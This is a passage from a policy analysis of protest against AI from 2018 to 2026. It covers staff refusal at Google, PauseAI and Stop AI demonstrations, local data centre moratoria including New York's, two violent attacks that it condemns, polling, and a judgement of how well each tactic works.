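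Piazza and Perretti's most useful finding for pauses may be that each additional reactor still under development nearby was associated with 18 percent more protest. They did not study pauses, but if a paused project worries people as much as an active one, a pause need not make a movement disband. The movement is most at risk of disbanding when the pause ends and the company completes the project. The study also does not show who will defend a ban 30 years later, when the original campaigners have retired and the threat is in the past.

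Switzerland has tried temporary pauses on both nuclear power and genetically modified crops. In 1990 voters rejected a nuclear phase-out but approved a ten-year halt to new reactors. The halt expired in 2000, and voters refused to renew it in 2003. Companies applied to build three new reactors in 2008, and only the Fukushima accident stopped them. Voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing modified crops in 2005, and parliament has extended it each time it was due to expire. The nuclear industry still had five working reactors, customers and trained staff when its pause ended, whereas no Swiss farmers were growing modified crops and shops did not want to sell them.

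If a pause has an end date, its supporters have to win again when it expires. If it lasts until a condition is met, the industry has to make the case for ending it, as in West Germany, which required a plan for nuclear waste before approving more reactors. But an industry or government can meet a condition. In 1999, European governments demanded labelling and tracing rules for genetically modified crops, and once the EU had adopted them, the case for refusing every new crop was much weaker. Taiwan's 2014 halt to construction of a nuclear plant had neither an end date nor a clear condition, and the plant became impossible to complete while politicians were still arguing about a referendum.

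## What have protests and attacks over AI changed so far?

Restrictions on artificial intelligence are too recent to show how well they last over decades, but Google has already dropped one. After a staff revolt in 2018, it promised not to build AI for weapons, and it abandoned that promise in 2025. Other campaigners have since marched, fasted, blocked doors and fought data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI. In April 2026 there were also attacks on the homes of a company chief and a city councillor.

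In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) studied 43 cases in which people made explicit demands of those who build, use or regulate AI. They found that success was often partial, reversible or limited in scope. Because they chose prominent, well-documented cases, the study can't show how often such campaigns succeed, but the results of the main AI protests fit this pattern.

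| Tactic | Campaign | Demand | Scale | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff refusal | Google employees, 2018 | End a military contract and never build weapons technology | More than 4,000 signatures | Google let the contract lapse and made a pledge, which it dropped in 2025 |
| Signalling | San Francisco march, July 2026 | Stop the race to build more powerful AI | Hundreds of people | No known policy change |
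| Nonviolent disruption | Blockade at OpenAI, February 2025 | Stop the development of human-level AI | Three arrests | Court case |
| Hunger strike | Anthropic and Google DeepMind offices, September 2025 | Halt the race | Three people | No commitment from either company |
| Nonviolent disruption | Sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office, August 2026 | Politicians should break with big technology companies | More than 30 students, 13 arrests | No known policy change |
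| Signalling and some disruption | Anthropic headquarters, November 2026 | Ban AI that designs its own successor | More than 100 people, about four arrests | No known policy change |
| Petitions, hearings and local votes | Opposition to data centres | Stop or limit construction | 833 groups in early 2026 | Cancelled and delayed projects, local moratoria, a pause in New York State |
| Violence | Shooting at a councillor's home, April 2026 | "No Data Centers" | 13 shots | The councillor kept supporting the project |
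| Violence | Firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, April 2026 | None made to a government or company | One man charged | Prosecution, more company security |

### Staff refusal at Google

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme set up in 2017, used AI to analyse drone video. Google supplied some of the technology, and many of its employees learned of the contract only in early 2018. More than 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and adopt a policy against ever building technology for war, and about a dozen resigned.

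In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. Days later Pichai published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The evidence that protest caused the decision is stronger here than for any later protest at an AI company. The concession came within months of the letter and addressed its two demands. The executive who announced the decision reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company. Pi and colleagues credit the employees with ending Google's work on Maven.

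Google's staff had the leverage that market pressure requires. Skilled AI researchers were scarce and could easily find work elsewhere, while the contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first. Google gave up more than that sum, because executives hoped the contract would lead to much larger military deals, but the loss was still small relative to the company's business. The banks that dropped Huntingdon Life Sciences had faced a similar choice, although they were responding partly to threats.

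The refusal mainly changed which companies did the work. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including the data company Palantir. Google also said in 2018 that it would continue to work with the military in other areas.

In February 2025 Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Its executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that companies and governments in democracies should work together on national security. Outsiders couldn't enforce the pledge because no law or contract bound Google to it. The employees who had forced the concession could only have protested again, and Google had already shown that it would fire protesters.

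In 2021, Google employees began a boycott campaign against Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government that Google shares with Amazon. In April 2024, some of them staged sit-ins at Google offices in New York and California. Google had police remove them, dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. Nimbus was worth $1.2 billion to the two companies, far more than Maven's initial value, and fewer employees joined the protest. Either difference could explain why Google gave way over Maven but not Nimbus.

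### PauseAI and the San Francisco march

PauseAI is the best-known group that campaigns mainly by signalling. It wants a temporary halt to the training of the most powerful general AI systems, and it rejects the label "anti-AI". The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, two months after the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The institute is now PauseAI's largest single funder. The group held its first protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels, according to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026).

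Most of PauseAI's protests have been small gatherings outside company offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. Its American branch, a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, also lobbies members of Congress. ControlAI, founded in 2023, holds no demonstrations but has persuaded members of both houses of the British Parliament to sign a statement on the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The signatures show that some politicians share the concern, but signing doesn't commit them to supporting a law.

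On 11 July 2026, hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, 2026, *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*). Their banners included "Stop the AI Race" and "Pause AI". No company or government is known to have changed a policy because of the march.

A march of hundreds, far smaller than the crowds at Brokdorf and in The Hague, does little to show politicians that many voters care. The San Francisco marchers also went to companies, which don't face elections, and asked them to stop competing. Any company that agreed on its own would fall behind its rivals, whereas British supermarkets that removed genetically modified ingredients were keeping up with their competitors.

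Students in England successfully opposed a grading algorithm in August 2020. The government had cancelled school-leaving exams because of Covid-19, and the exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers proposed. The model lowered nearly 40 percent of them. Students protested, and the government went back to the teachers' grades four days after the results came out.

Pi and colleagues credit the students with forcing the withdrawal, though pressure also came from Scotland's earlier decision to drop its own adjusted grades and from unhappy politicians in the governing party. The case met two of the conditions that Pi and colleagues found to matter, since each student could see exactly what the algorithm had done to them and ministers had an alternative ready. Campaigners against future AI systems have neither advantage, because the catastrophe they fear hasn't happened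 and no one can offer a company a cheap substitute for the technology it exists to build.

### Blockades, hunger strikes and arrests

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after a dispute with PauseAI over tactics. Both had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law in protests. PauseAI would not allow it, and Elmore told Goldman that she had "kicked them out".

In February 2025 police arrested three Stop AI protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The trial over the group's protests there became a source of publicity, as trials had for French crop-pullers. That November someone from the public defender's office, which represented the protesters, made national headlines by walking on stage at a San Francisco theatre to serve OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to appear at the trial. But the court also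 restricted the campaign. A judge had barred Reichstadter from OpenAI's premises after an earlier arrest, and in December he went to jail for allegedly breaking that order.

Three people went on hunger strike outside AI company offices in September 2025, Reichstadter at Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco and the other two at Google DeepMind's office in London. The two in London asked DeepMind to say it would stop developing more powerful models if its main rivals did the same. This demand dealt with the problem of competition better than a call for one company to stop, but DeepMind didn't make the commitment.

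Earlier hunger strikes preceded concessions over modified crops in France and nuclear power in Taiwan, but the French strikers were backed by a government promise and the Taiwanese strikers by mass street occupations. The AI hunger strikers had neither, and they were addressing companies rather than governments.

The sit-in at OpenAI's Washington office had different aims. On 10 August 2026, more than 30 students occupied the lobby for two hours, until police arrested 13 of them for unlawful entry (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The climate group Sunrise Movement organised the sit-in with QuitGPT, a campaign against OpenAI. It was one of a series of protests that month, in more than 20 states, urging politicians to "Dump Big Tech". One organiser spoke about jobs, drinking water and the influence of company money on elections, not about human extinction.

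This broader set of complaints could attract people PauseAI doesn't reach, and it is aimed at politicians, who can lose votes over it. But it makes success harder to define, because a senator could refuse OpenAI's donations without supporting any rule on how the company develops AI.

On 19 November 2026, more than 100 people rallied outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco, and police arrested about four of them, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026). Protesters also gathered in New York. Anthropic's shares had begun trading that day in the largest public offering on record. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI leaders of "gambling with our lives".

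Some of the protesters wanted AI companies to ban recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help. Anthropic says on its website that this isn't inevitable but could "come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The company and its critics therefore agree on part of the danger but disagree about whether Anthropic should renounce recursive self-improvement unilaterally. The protest isn't known to have changed the company's position.

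None of these actions disrupted much. Protesters at Wyhl stopped construction of a nuclear plant by occupying the site for most of a year. A two-hour lobby sit-in doesn't stop engineers from training a model, and a blocked door delays them for a morning. No protest at an AI company has come close to meeting Kolb's conditions for the disruption mechanism. The protests may have drawn attention to the issue, but nobody has separated their effect from that of the constant news about AI.

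### How much building have data centre opponents stopped?

Local campaigns against data centres have affected far more decisions than protests at AI companies. Residents object at public hearings, collect signatures, press councillors and sometimes go to court. They mostly complain about electricity bills, water, noise and land use.

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, a research project of 10a Labs. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reported that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data center projects between January and March, worth about $130 billion. That was roughly as much as in all of 2025. The number of active opposition groups more than doubled in three months, to 833 in 49 states, according to Stan (2026), in *Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion*. In the second quarter, the number of blocked or delayed projects fell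 to 45, worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

The 75 blocked projects in Stan's headline include some that opponents only delayed, and those may still get permission months later. Developers also sometimes explore more sites than they intend to use, so the value of the affected projects overstates the investment that opponents prevented. A project that runs into local opposition may also lack power, customers or finance, as many reactors did in the 1970s. Data Center Watch sells detailed versions of its reports, so it has an interest in the subject, although it describes its research as nonpartisan.

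Individual cases give firmer evidence. In September 2025 Google withdrew a plan for a data centre in south-east Indianapolis shortly before a council vote it seemed likely to lose. A month earlier a developer had withdrawn a project in St Charles, Missouri, after residents packed public meetings, and the city then adopted a one-year moratorium. In both places the opposition came before the decision, and elected officials had the power to reject the project.

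Moratoria are easier to verify than delays. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) described several local moratoria from the summer of 2026, and New York adopted the first statewide one.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Length of pause | Was there a local project? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superior, Wisconsin | 16 June | One year | No, but Google had proposed one in a neighbouring city |
| Santa Fe County, New Mexico | 30 June | 18 months | No, the county acted in advance |
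| New York State | 14 July | Up to one year | Applies to all new large data centres |
| Harpersville, Alabama | 3 August | Six months | No, but developers had approached nearby towns |
| Independence County, Arkansas | 10 August | Until the end of 2031 | No specific proposal |

These moratoria give officials time to write rules before developers arrive, which is also when opponents of nuclear power, modified crops and fracking had the most success. But a town that bans something nobody has proposed to build there gives up little and doesn't yet stop any construction, so counting moratoria would exaggerate their effect.

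State legislators also filed more than 300 bills on data centres in the first six weeks of 2026, and members of both parties proposed moratoria in 14 states. Maine came within one House vote of adopting a statewide ban. Campaigners and officials proposed 17 ballot measures on data centres for 2026, covering zoning, noise, water, whether voters should approve new projects, and similar questions. Data Center Watch found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres decided elections, but candidates in both parties increasingly campaigned on the issue.

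### What caused New York's pause?

In June 2026 New York's legislature passed a one-year data centre moratorium. Without waiting for the bill to become law, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order on 14 July (Hughes, 2026, *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*). The order stopped state environmental permits for new large data centres for up to a year, according to her press release (WebWire, *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*).

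The lawmakers' version was more extensive, and Hochul had not said whether she would sign it, according to Brown (2026), in *New York governor orders first statewide data center moratorium*. So her order looks partly like a way to meet the demand for a pause while keeping control of its terms. She was also running for re-election that November. Protest had made data centres an issue in public meetings and in the state capitol, so the order of events fits the public preference mechanism.

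Electricity prices are the main rival explanation. A governor might worry about a strained grid and rising bills even if nobody protested. Hochul gave bills, water and noise as her reasons for the moratorium (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). But these were also the opponents' main complaints, so we can't tell from them whether she was responding to the protest or to the problems themselves. The same question applies to Texas, where Republican governor Greg Abbott ordered a statewide pause on grid connections and an audit in the summer of 2026, although the state's leaders usually welcome new industry.

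Protest and electricity costs probably worked together. Higher electricity bills gave people far from any building site a reason to care about data centres, and organised groups turned that worry into proposed laws, hearings and votes. Unlike the state's earlier pause on fracking, which had no fixed end and led to a ban, Hochul's order lasts a year at most. After that, its supporters will have to win again or persuade the legislature to act.

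### Do these restrictions affect AI or only its location?

Measured by the number of official decisions, local opposition to data centres has had the clearest effect on policy of any protest over AI so far. The other main candidate is city bans on police facial recognition. Those bans covered few places, and several cities later loosened them, but they limited what the authorities could do with AI, whereas a data centre moratorium limits only where a company can put its computers.

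During New York's year-long pause, state officials are to study the environmental impact of data centres and work on rules that would make them pay more for electricity or supply their own. Hochul also wants to repeal a sales tax exemption and help towns get money from developers. A company that can afford these conditions could build once the pause ends. None of the conditions concerns how powerful an AI system is, how its developer tests it or what people use it for.

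Companies can also go elsewhere. Superior adopted its moratorium because Google had proposed a $2 billion data centre in Hermantown, across the state border in Minnesota. The vote protected Superior from a similar project but gave it no say over the one in Hermantown. Some German drug companies likewise moved their biotechnology investment abroad in the 1980s.

Restrictions on where data centers can be built could still plausibly slow AI down, because training and running advanced models takes enormous computing power and opposition groups now exist in almost every state. If enough places refuse data centers, developers will have to accept worse sites, longer waits and higher costs. Lawsuits caused similar problems for West German reactors, but the delays mattered most because electricity demand grew less than expected. Demand for AI computing is still growing quickly, so companies have more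 reason to wait, pay or move than the utilities had.

The effect on AI development also depends on which projects opponents stop. Data centres store files, run websites and process payments as well as train AI, so blocking one may raise the price of ordinary cloud computing without delaying a new model. The figures from Data Center Watch don't separate these uses. Counts of disrupted projects also don't show whether a developer postponed a model because it couldn't get a site, or whether the total computing capacity that companies bring into use has fallen. Either would be better evidence of an effect on AI development.

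Many local opponents want a quiet neighbourhood and a stable electricity bill, so they have won if the project goes to another county. For PauseAI, that result changes almost nothing. The two movements can work together against a particular project, but a company could satisfy the local opponents without giving PauseAI anything.

### Two attacks in April 2026

Early on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of city-county councillor Ron Gibson and left a note that read "No Data Centers", Mirror Indy reported. Gibson's eight-year-old son was in the house, but nobody was hurt. Five days earlier, a city commission had approved a data centre that Gibson supported, according to Good Morning America (2026).

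Police described the shooting as an isolated, targeted attack. They had not identified a suspect when CBS News reported on the case that month, and there is no public record of an arrest since. Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026) reported that Gibson still supported the project after the attack, and that opposition in the county had been widespread but never violent before.

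Seven months earlier, Google had withdrawn from another part of Indianapolis after residents put pressure on council members before they voted. In Gibson's case, officials had already approved the project before the shooting, so a different tactic might not have stopped it either. But the attack gave Gibson a reason to stand firm, because any retreat would have looked like giving in to gunfire.

Four days after the shooting in Indianapolis, a firebomb set fire to a gate at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was injured. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas, who is also accused of then going to OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it down. Authorities allege he travelled to the city to kill Altman. According to the federal complaint, he had written about AI's danger to humanity and "our impending extinction", as OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI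 CEO's home* (2026) reported.

He faces federal charges and state charges, the latter including attempted murder and attempted arson. He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May, according to Newsday (2026). His lawyers say he was having an acute mental health crisis and that prosecutors have overcharged what was "a property crime at best", Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reported. The judge considered him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

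At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that the defendant had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. His lawyer said the defence wasn't seeking it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court is known to have ruled on the allegations since. If the defence is right about his state of mind, his case is weaker evidence about the AI protest movement than his writings suggest.

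### How campaigners, companies and police responded

Opponents of AI condemned both attacks. In Indianapolis, a neighbourhood group that had fought the data centre denounced the shooting, according to Mirror Indy. PauseAI and Stop AI both said the man accused of attacking Altman's home had never been a member.

He had, however, used both groups' online forums. PauseAI found 34 messages from him over two years and said none explicitly called for violence, although in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act". On Stop AI's forum, he asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after moderators told him it would, according to the group. Moderators kept talk of violence off the forum, but they couldn't tell what he would do elsewhere.

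In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after callers told police that Kirchner, a founder of Stop AI, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. Stop AI said that a senior member had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who tried to stop him from buying weapons. The group warned the authorities and the AI companies. Kirchner was still missing in April 2026, and no court has tested the allegations against him. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

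The attack on Altman's home caused problems for campaigners even though they had rejected violence. Elmore was travelling to Washington for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she had to spend her time answering questions about the suspect. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who criticises both groups, argued that warnings of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even without a call to violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it is a mistake to confuse people who want regulation with people who want to destroy technology. He also thought that ignoring their concerns would make violence more likely.

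Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a professor at the Royal Military College of Canada, made a criticism of AI companies similar to Weiss-Blatt's, telling *The Guardian* that technology executives' own predictions were responsible for much of the radicalisation. AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change*, which summarises the newspaper's report, reports that leading AI firms were hiring experts in national security and counter-terrorism. The FBI promised to prosecute violent attacks aggressively. Researchers warned the authorities against treating peaceful critics as extremists, because surveillance of lawful protest could push more people towards violence.

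Authorities have so far relied mainly on existing criminal law, but new offences could still follow. Britain and the United States passed special laws to protect animal research six and seven years after the campaign against Huntingdon Life Sciences began, when attacks had become a pattern.

It is also unclear whether the attacks changed public opinion. There is no before-and-after survey for April 2026 like Social Change Lab's on the M25 blockade, and the figures on data centres are only a rough substitute. The number of projects that opponents blocked or delayed fell from 75 in the first quarter to 45 in the quarter that began with the shooting. That could reflect a backlash, but the first-quarter figure was a record, and many legislatures finish their sessions in spring. Opponents also kept winning elsewhere, including in New York, where the legislature passed its moratorium two months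 after the Indianapolis shooting.

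## Which of these lessons carry over to AI policy?

Protest over AI has so far changed where companies can build data centres much more than how they develop AI. Whether campaigners can do more depends partly on the conditions that helped or hindered earlier movements. The table compares AI in late 2026 with nuclear power in 1975, when opponents occupied the site at Wyhl, and with genetically modified crops in Europe in 1998, when the EU stopped approving them.

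| Condition | Nuclear power, 1975 | Modified crops in Europe, 1998 | AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already invested | Heavy in countries with reactors, none in Denmark or Ireland | Little in Europe, much more in North America | Very heavy and still rising |
| Elite conflict | Low in most governing parties | High, with governments openly split | High in the United States, but the president opposes a slowdown |
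| Public opinion | Often favourable, organised opposition still young | Turning hostile | Wary of AI, hostile to local data centres |
| Companies exposed to customers | Few, since utilities were often monopolies | Many, especially supermarkets | Some, but customers mostly switch to another AI company |
| Places to intervene | Many in West Germany, few in France | Many, since a few governments could block approval | Many for buildings, few for AI models |
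| International competition | Mostly over energy and exports | Mostly over trade | Intense, and partly military |

### Money and allies

Opponents of AI are up against far more investment than opponents of a first Danish or Irish reactor were. Ohio and Illinois each have more than 200 working data centres (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*), and one project in New Mexico would cost $165 billion (*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, 2026). This investment protects the industry more than it protects any single project, because a town that refuses a new data centre loses little.

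Conflict among elites was the factor most closely linked with abandoned reactors in Kolb's comparison, and AI campaigners now have more of it to work with. Harrison wrote in 2023 that the lack of political allies was the main obstacle to a pause in AI development. By June 2026, Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were both attacking AI as a threat to working people (Axios, *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*, 2026). Leaders of AI companies have also called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Trump has resisted one because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

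The midterm elections of November 2026 brought more critics of data centres into office. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown unseated Senator Jon Husted, whom he had called "the face of data centers". Gina Hinojosa won the governorship of Texas after calling for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Analysts expected new Democratic governors to slow construction (CBS News, 2026, *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say*). Senator Ed Markey predicted so many subpoenas for technology executives that they would need to "plant new forests" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). These results don't prove that data centres decided the races, since the candidates disagreed about much else.

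Congress has not yet passed a law in response to the disagreement. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* judged two data center bills very unlikely to pass soon, but a sign of what might happen under a more sceptical president. Other proposals would regulate AI models themselves. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI's abilities grow, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Only one Republican backs the draft.

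States have moved faster than the federal government. In 2025 California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar one. Advocacy groups won these laws mainly by lobbying, without mass protest. The gap between the states and Washington fits Kolb's evidence, in which splits inside governing parties mattered most. Critics of data centres now govern some states, while the president supports the centres.

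### What voters want

Public opinion is more favourable to opponents of AI than it was to opponents in many of the earlier disputes. In September 2026, 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In another poll the next month, 57 percent said AI was bad for society (Political Wire, *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society*, 2026). A Gallup poll found 71 percent against an AI data centre in their area, compared with 53 percent against a nuclear power plant (ZNetwork, *The data center fight is going global*).

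This majority has less political power than its size suggests, because neither party has a clear advantage on AI. In Labow's poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and the rest were split almost evenly. A politician who takes up the cause therefore can't be sure of winning votes with it.

Many Americans would also like to slow AI but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* tested two replies to the argument for building more data centres. A promise to protect consumers and make technology companies pay their share had a net rating of +44, compared with +4 for a call to slow or stop construction. A government under pressure can therefore offer rules on electricity bills and expect most voters to accept them.

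Finally, hostility to data centres isn't the same as hostility to AI. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026) found that opposition rose from 49 to 61 percent in four months, while views of AI and demand for regulation stayed the same. If the campaigns were changing people's minds about AI in general, those views and that demand should have changed too.

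### Customers, permits and China

An AI boycott would require people to give up something they find useful, which few of the successful consumer campaigns did. European shoppers lost nothing when supermarkets removed genetically modified ingredients, and drivers who avoided Shell could still buy petrol elsewhere. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that Americans were using AI more even though their opinion of it had got worse.

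AI companies are also awkward targets. The well-known ones are popular for other products, while many people barely know the ones that depend on AI. In a December 2025 survey of 4,655 people, reported in Climate Power's *America Is All In AI Data Centers Research* (2026), 78 percent viewed Google favourably and 19 percent unfavourably. For OpenAI the figures were 29 and 36 percent, and 79 percent hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to judge it. Someone who leaves one chatbot will usually find another just as good, and their custom then funds a rival's research.

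Opponents have many more places to intervene against a building, which needs land, water, power and usually a vote, than against an AI model. In 1999 a handful of European governments could block a crop for the whole EU, but no American state can keep a model off the national market. If one state restricted training, a company could train its models in another. Harrison expected this in 2023, and doubted that states would push one another towards stricter rules as European governments had.

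The sharpest contrast between AI and modified crops is competition with China, because nobody thought a country without modified maize would be less safe from attack. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, have all argued that regulation could cost the United States its lead. Voters seem less worried. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most of the 1,741 voters surveyed in February 2026 preferred safety rules even if these allowed China to catch up. Ortutay and Sanders report that slightly fewer than half of adults rate competition with China as highly important, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

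Survey respondents can accept a risk without facing any consequences, but a president who accepts it will take the blame if it goes wrong. The competition argument therefore works mainly on officials, which limits how much campaigners can gain by winning over more of the public. Like the Freeze campaign, they could ask both the United States and China to stop together, but then they would depend on a Chinese government that American voters can't remove.

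### Speed

AI differs most clearly from nuclear power in how quickly it is developed. A reactor takes years to build in one place, so opponents at Wyhl or Brokdorf knew where to go and had time to organise. A company can train a model in months on computers spread over several sites, without announcing it. Parliaments may still be debating rules for one generation of models when companies release the next.

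Some campaigners take hope from the British campaign against the slave trade. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, pointed out in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that abolitionists quickly turned public opinion against a trade on which much of the economy depended. But the law that ended the trade came twenty years after they founded their committee in 1787, which is too slow for anyone who expects dangerous AI within a few years.

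A shock could shorten the process. Harrison considers "trigger events" the main uncertainty, and notes that they need not involve the technology itself. Mad cow disease, for example, had nothing to do with genetic modification. The German reaction to Fukushima suggests that such events have the most effect where a movement and sympathetic politicians are already in place. That is a reason to organise before one happens, even if the early protests achieve little.

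### What makes people act

In a preregistered trial in March 2026, Social Change Lab tested which messages about AI lead people to act. The 3,467 participants, all British adults, read about different harms from AI and then reported how willing they were to act. On the trial's index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

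The reason the extinction message did so badly is less certain. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) suggests that people push away thoughts of their own death, find very rapid change hard to imagine, and feel powerless in a story with nobody left to rescue. These explanations are plausible, but the trial did not test them. Because it assigned people to messages rather than emotions, it also can't show that making someone angry causes them to act.

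*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* finds the same pattern in behaviour. PauseAI's largest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and ended the project. The comparison is weak because signing a petition takes far less effort than travelling to a march. The essay also cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in which reading about extinction raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about nearer harms. Campaigners who talk about extinction may not recruit many people, but they probably don't distract from nearer harms.

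Politicising AI could also make people less ready to mobilise. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found this effect in a preregistered survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. The effect could hurt campaigners who hope to benefit if one party adopts their cause.

None of these studies measured how people react to a blockade, a march or an attack over AI. The nearest evidence comes from two Annenberg surveys, one ending in March 2026 and the other running from mid-June to mid-July, which happened to fall before and after the April attacks in Indianapolis and San Francisco. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points between the surveys, so any backlash was too small to reverse the trend. The surveys can't show whether opposition would have risen further without the attacks.

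### Mass movement or private persuasion?

Campaigners disagree about whether to build a mass movement. For years people worried about AI risk mostly worked privately, by taking jobs in AI companies, advising officials and writing policy. Transformer credits this approach with safety tests in the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and Britain's AI Security Institute. But Trump later rescinded Biden's order, and the EU has moved to weaken and delay its law.

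Supporters of a mass movement think public pressure would make such gains harder to undo. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US says that a pause is already popular and that his job is to turn that popularity into action. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues that votes outweigh money only when a dispute draws public attention, and reports that the industry has a $125 million political fund and 3,570 registered federal lobbyists. In Waging Nonviolence (2025), Social Change Lab saw resistance to AI as scattered and local, and hoped it could unite as the climate movement had.

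The researcher Anton Leicht expects a broad movement to fill up with simplistic demands and to link serious organisations with "perceived crackpot protesters". Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist, told Transformer that allies who understand the issue poorly would overwhelm the experts, citing arguments over data centres' water use as an example. *Don't associate AI safety with activism* goes further, claiming that much of the public now assumes activists do harm. De Simone shares one of these fears and wants to avoid what happened to climate change in the United States, where it became one party's cause.

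The historical evidence supports part of each case. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth worked privately with European regulators while they campaigned in public, so a group can do both. There is good experimental evidence that blockades and property damage make a cause look extreme, but much less that ordinary marches do. In the experiments that Orazani and colleagues pooled, nonviolent protest slightly raised support. Leicht's worry about demands is harder to answer, because a coalition that depends on local opponents of data centres could settle for a deal that does nothing about advanced AI.

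Harrison recommends a middle course and advises against sabotage. He thinks campaigners should stress injustice, such as executives admitting that AI could be catastrophic while they keep building it, because arguments about probability rarely move people. The finding on anger fits this advice. He also favors alliances with artists, whose work companies use to train AI, but doubts that groups concerned with bias and surveillance would cooperate, since some of them dismiss talk of extinction.

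Stop AI defends nonviolent lawbreaking, and its members have appealed to Chenoweth and Stephan's research on civil resistance, but that research is a poor guide to regulating companies. A better argument is that persistent protest holds a company's attention. Michael Trazzi, who fasted outside Google DeepMind's office, told Transformer that a company can ignore a one-day protest but not people who come back every day and are "actually being annoying". DeepMind still ignored his demand.

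### How each tactic is likely to fare

The confidence levels below are judgements about the stated effect, not calculated probabilities.

| Tactic | Mechanism it needs | Likely effect on AI policy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signalling | Public preference | Small at present, larger through elections and ballots | Medium |
| Litigation | Judicial | Delays and conditions for data centres, little effect on models | Medium |
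| Local permit fights | Public preference, sometimes judicial | Large effect on sites | High |
| | | Noticeable slowing of AI development | Low |
| Market pressure | Lost customers or investors | Changes to single products or contracts | Medium |
| Staff refusal | Loss of workers who are hard to replace | Company concessions that may not last | Medium |
| Nonviolent disruption | Disruption | Publicity, but no concessions at the present scale | Medium |
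| Property destruction | Higher costs for companies | Brief local delays and harsher penalties | Fairly high |
| Violence | Fear | No lasting restriction, and harm to campaigners | High |

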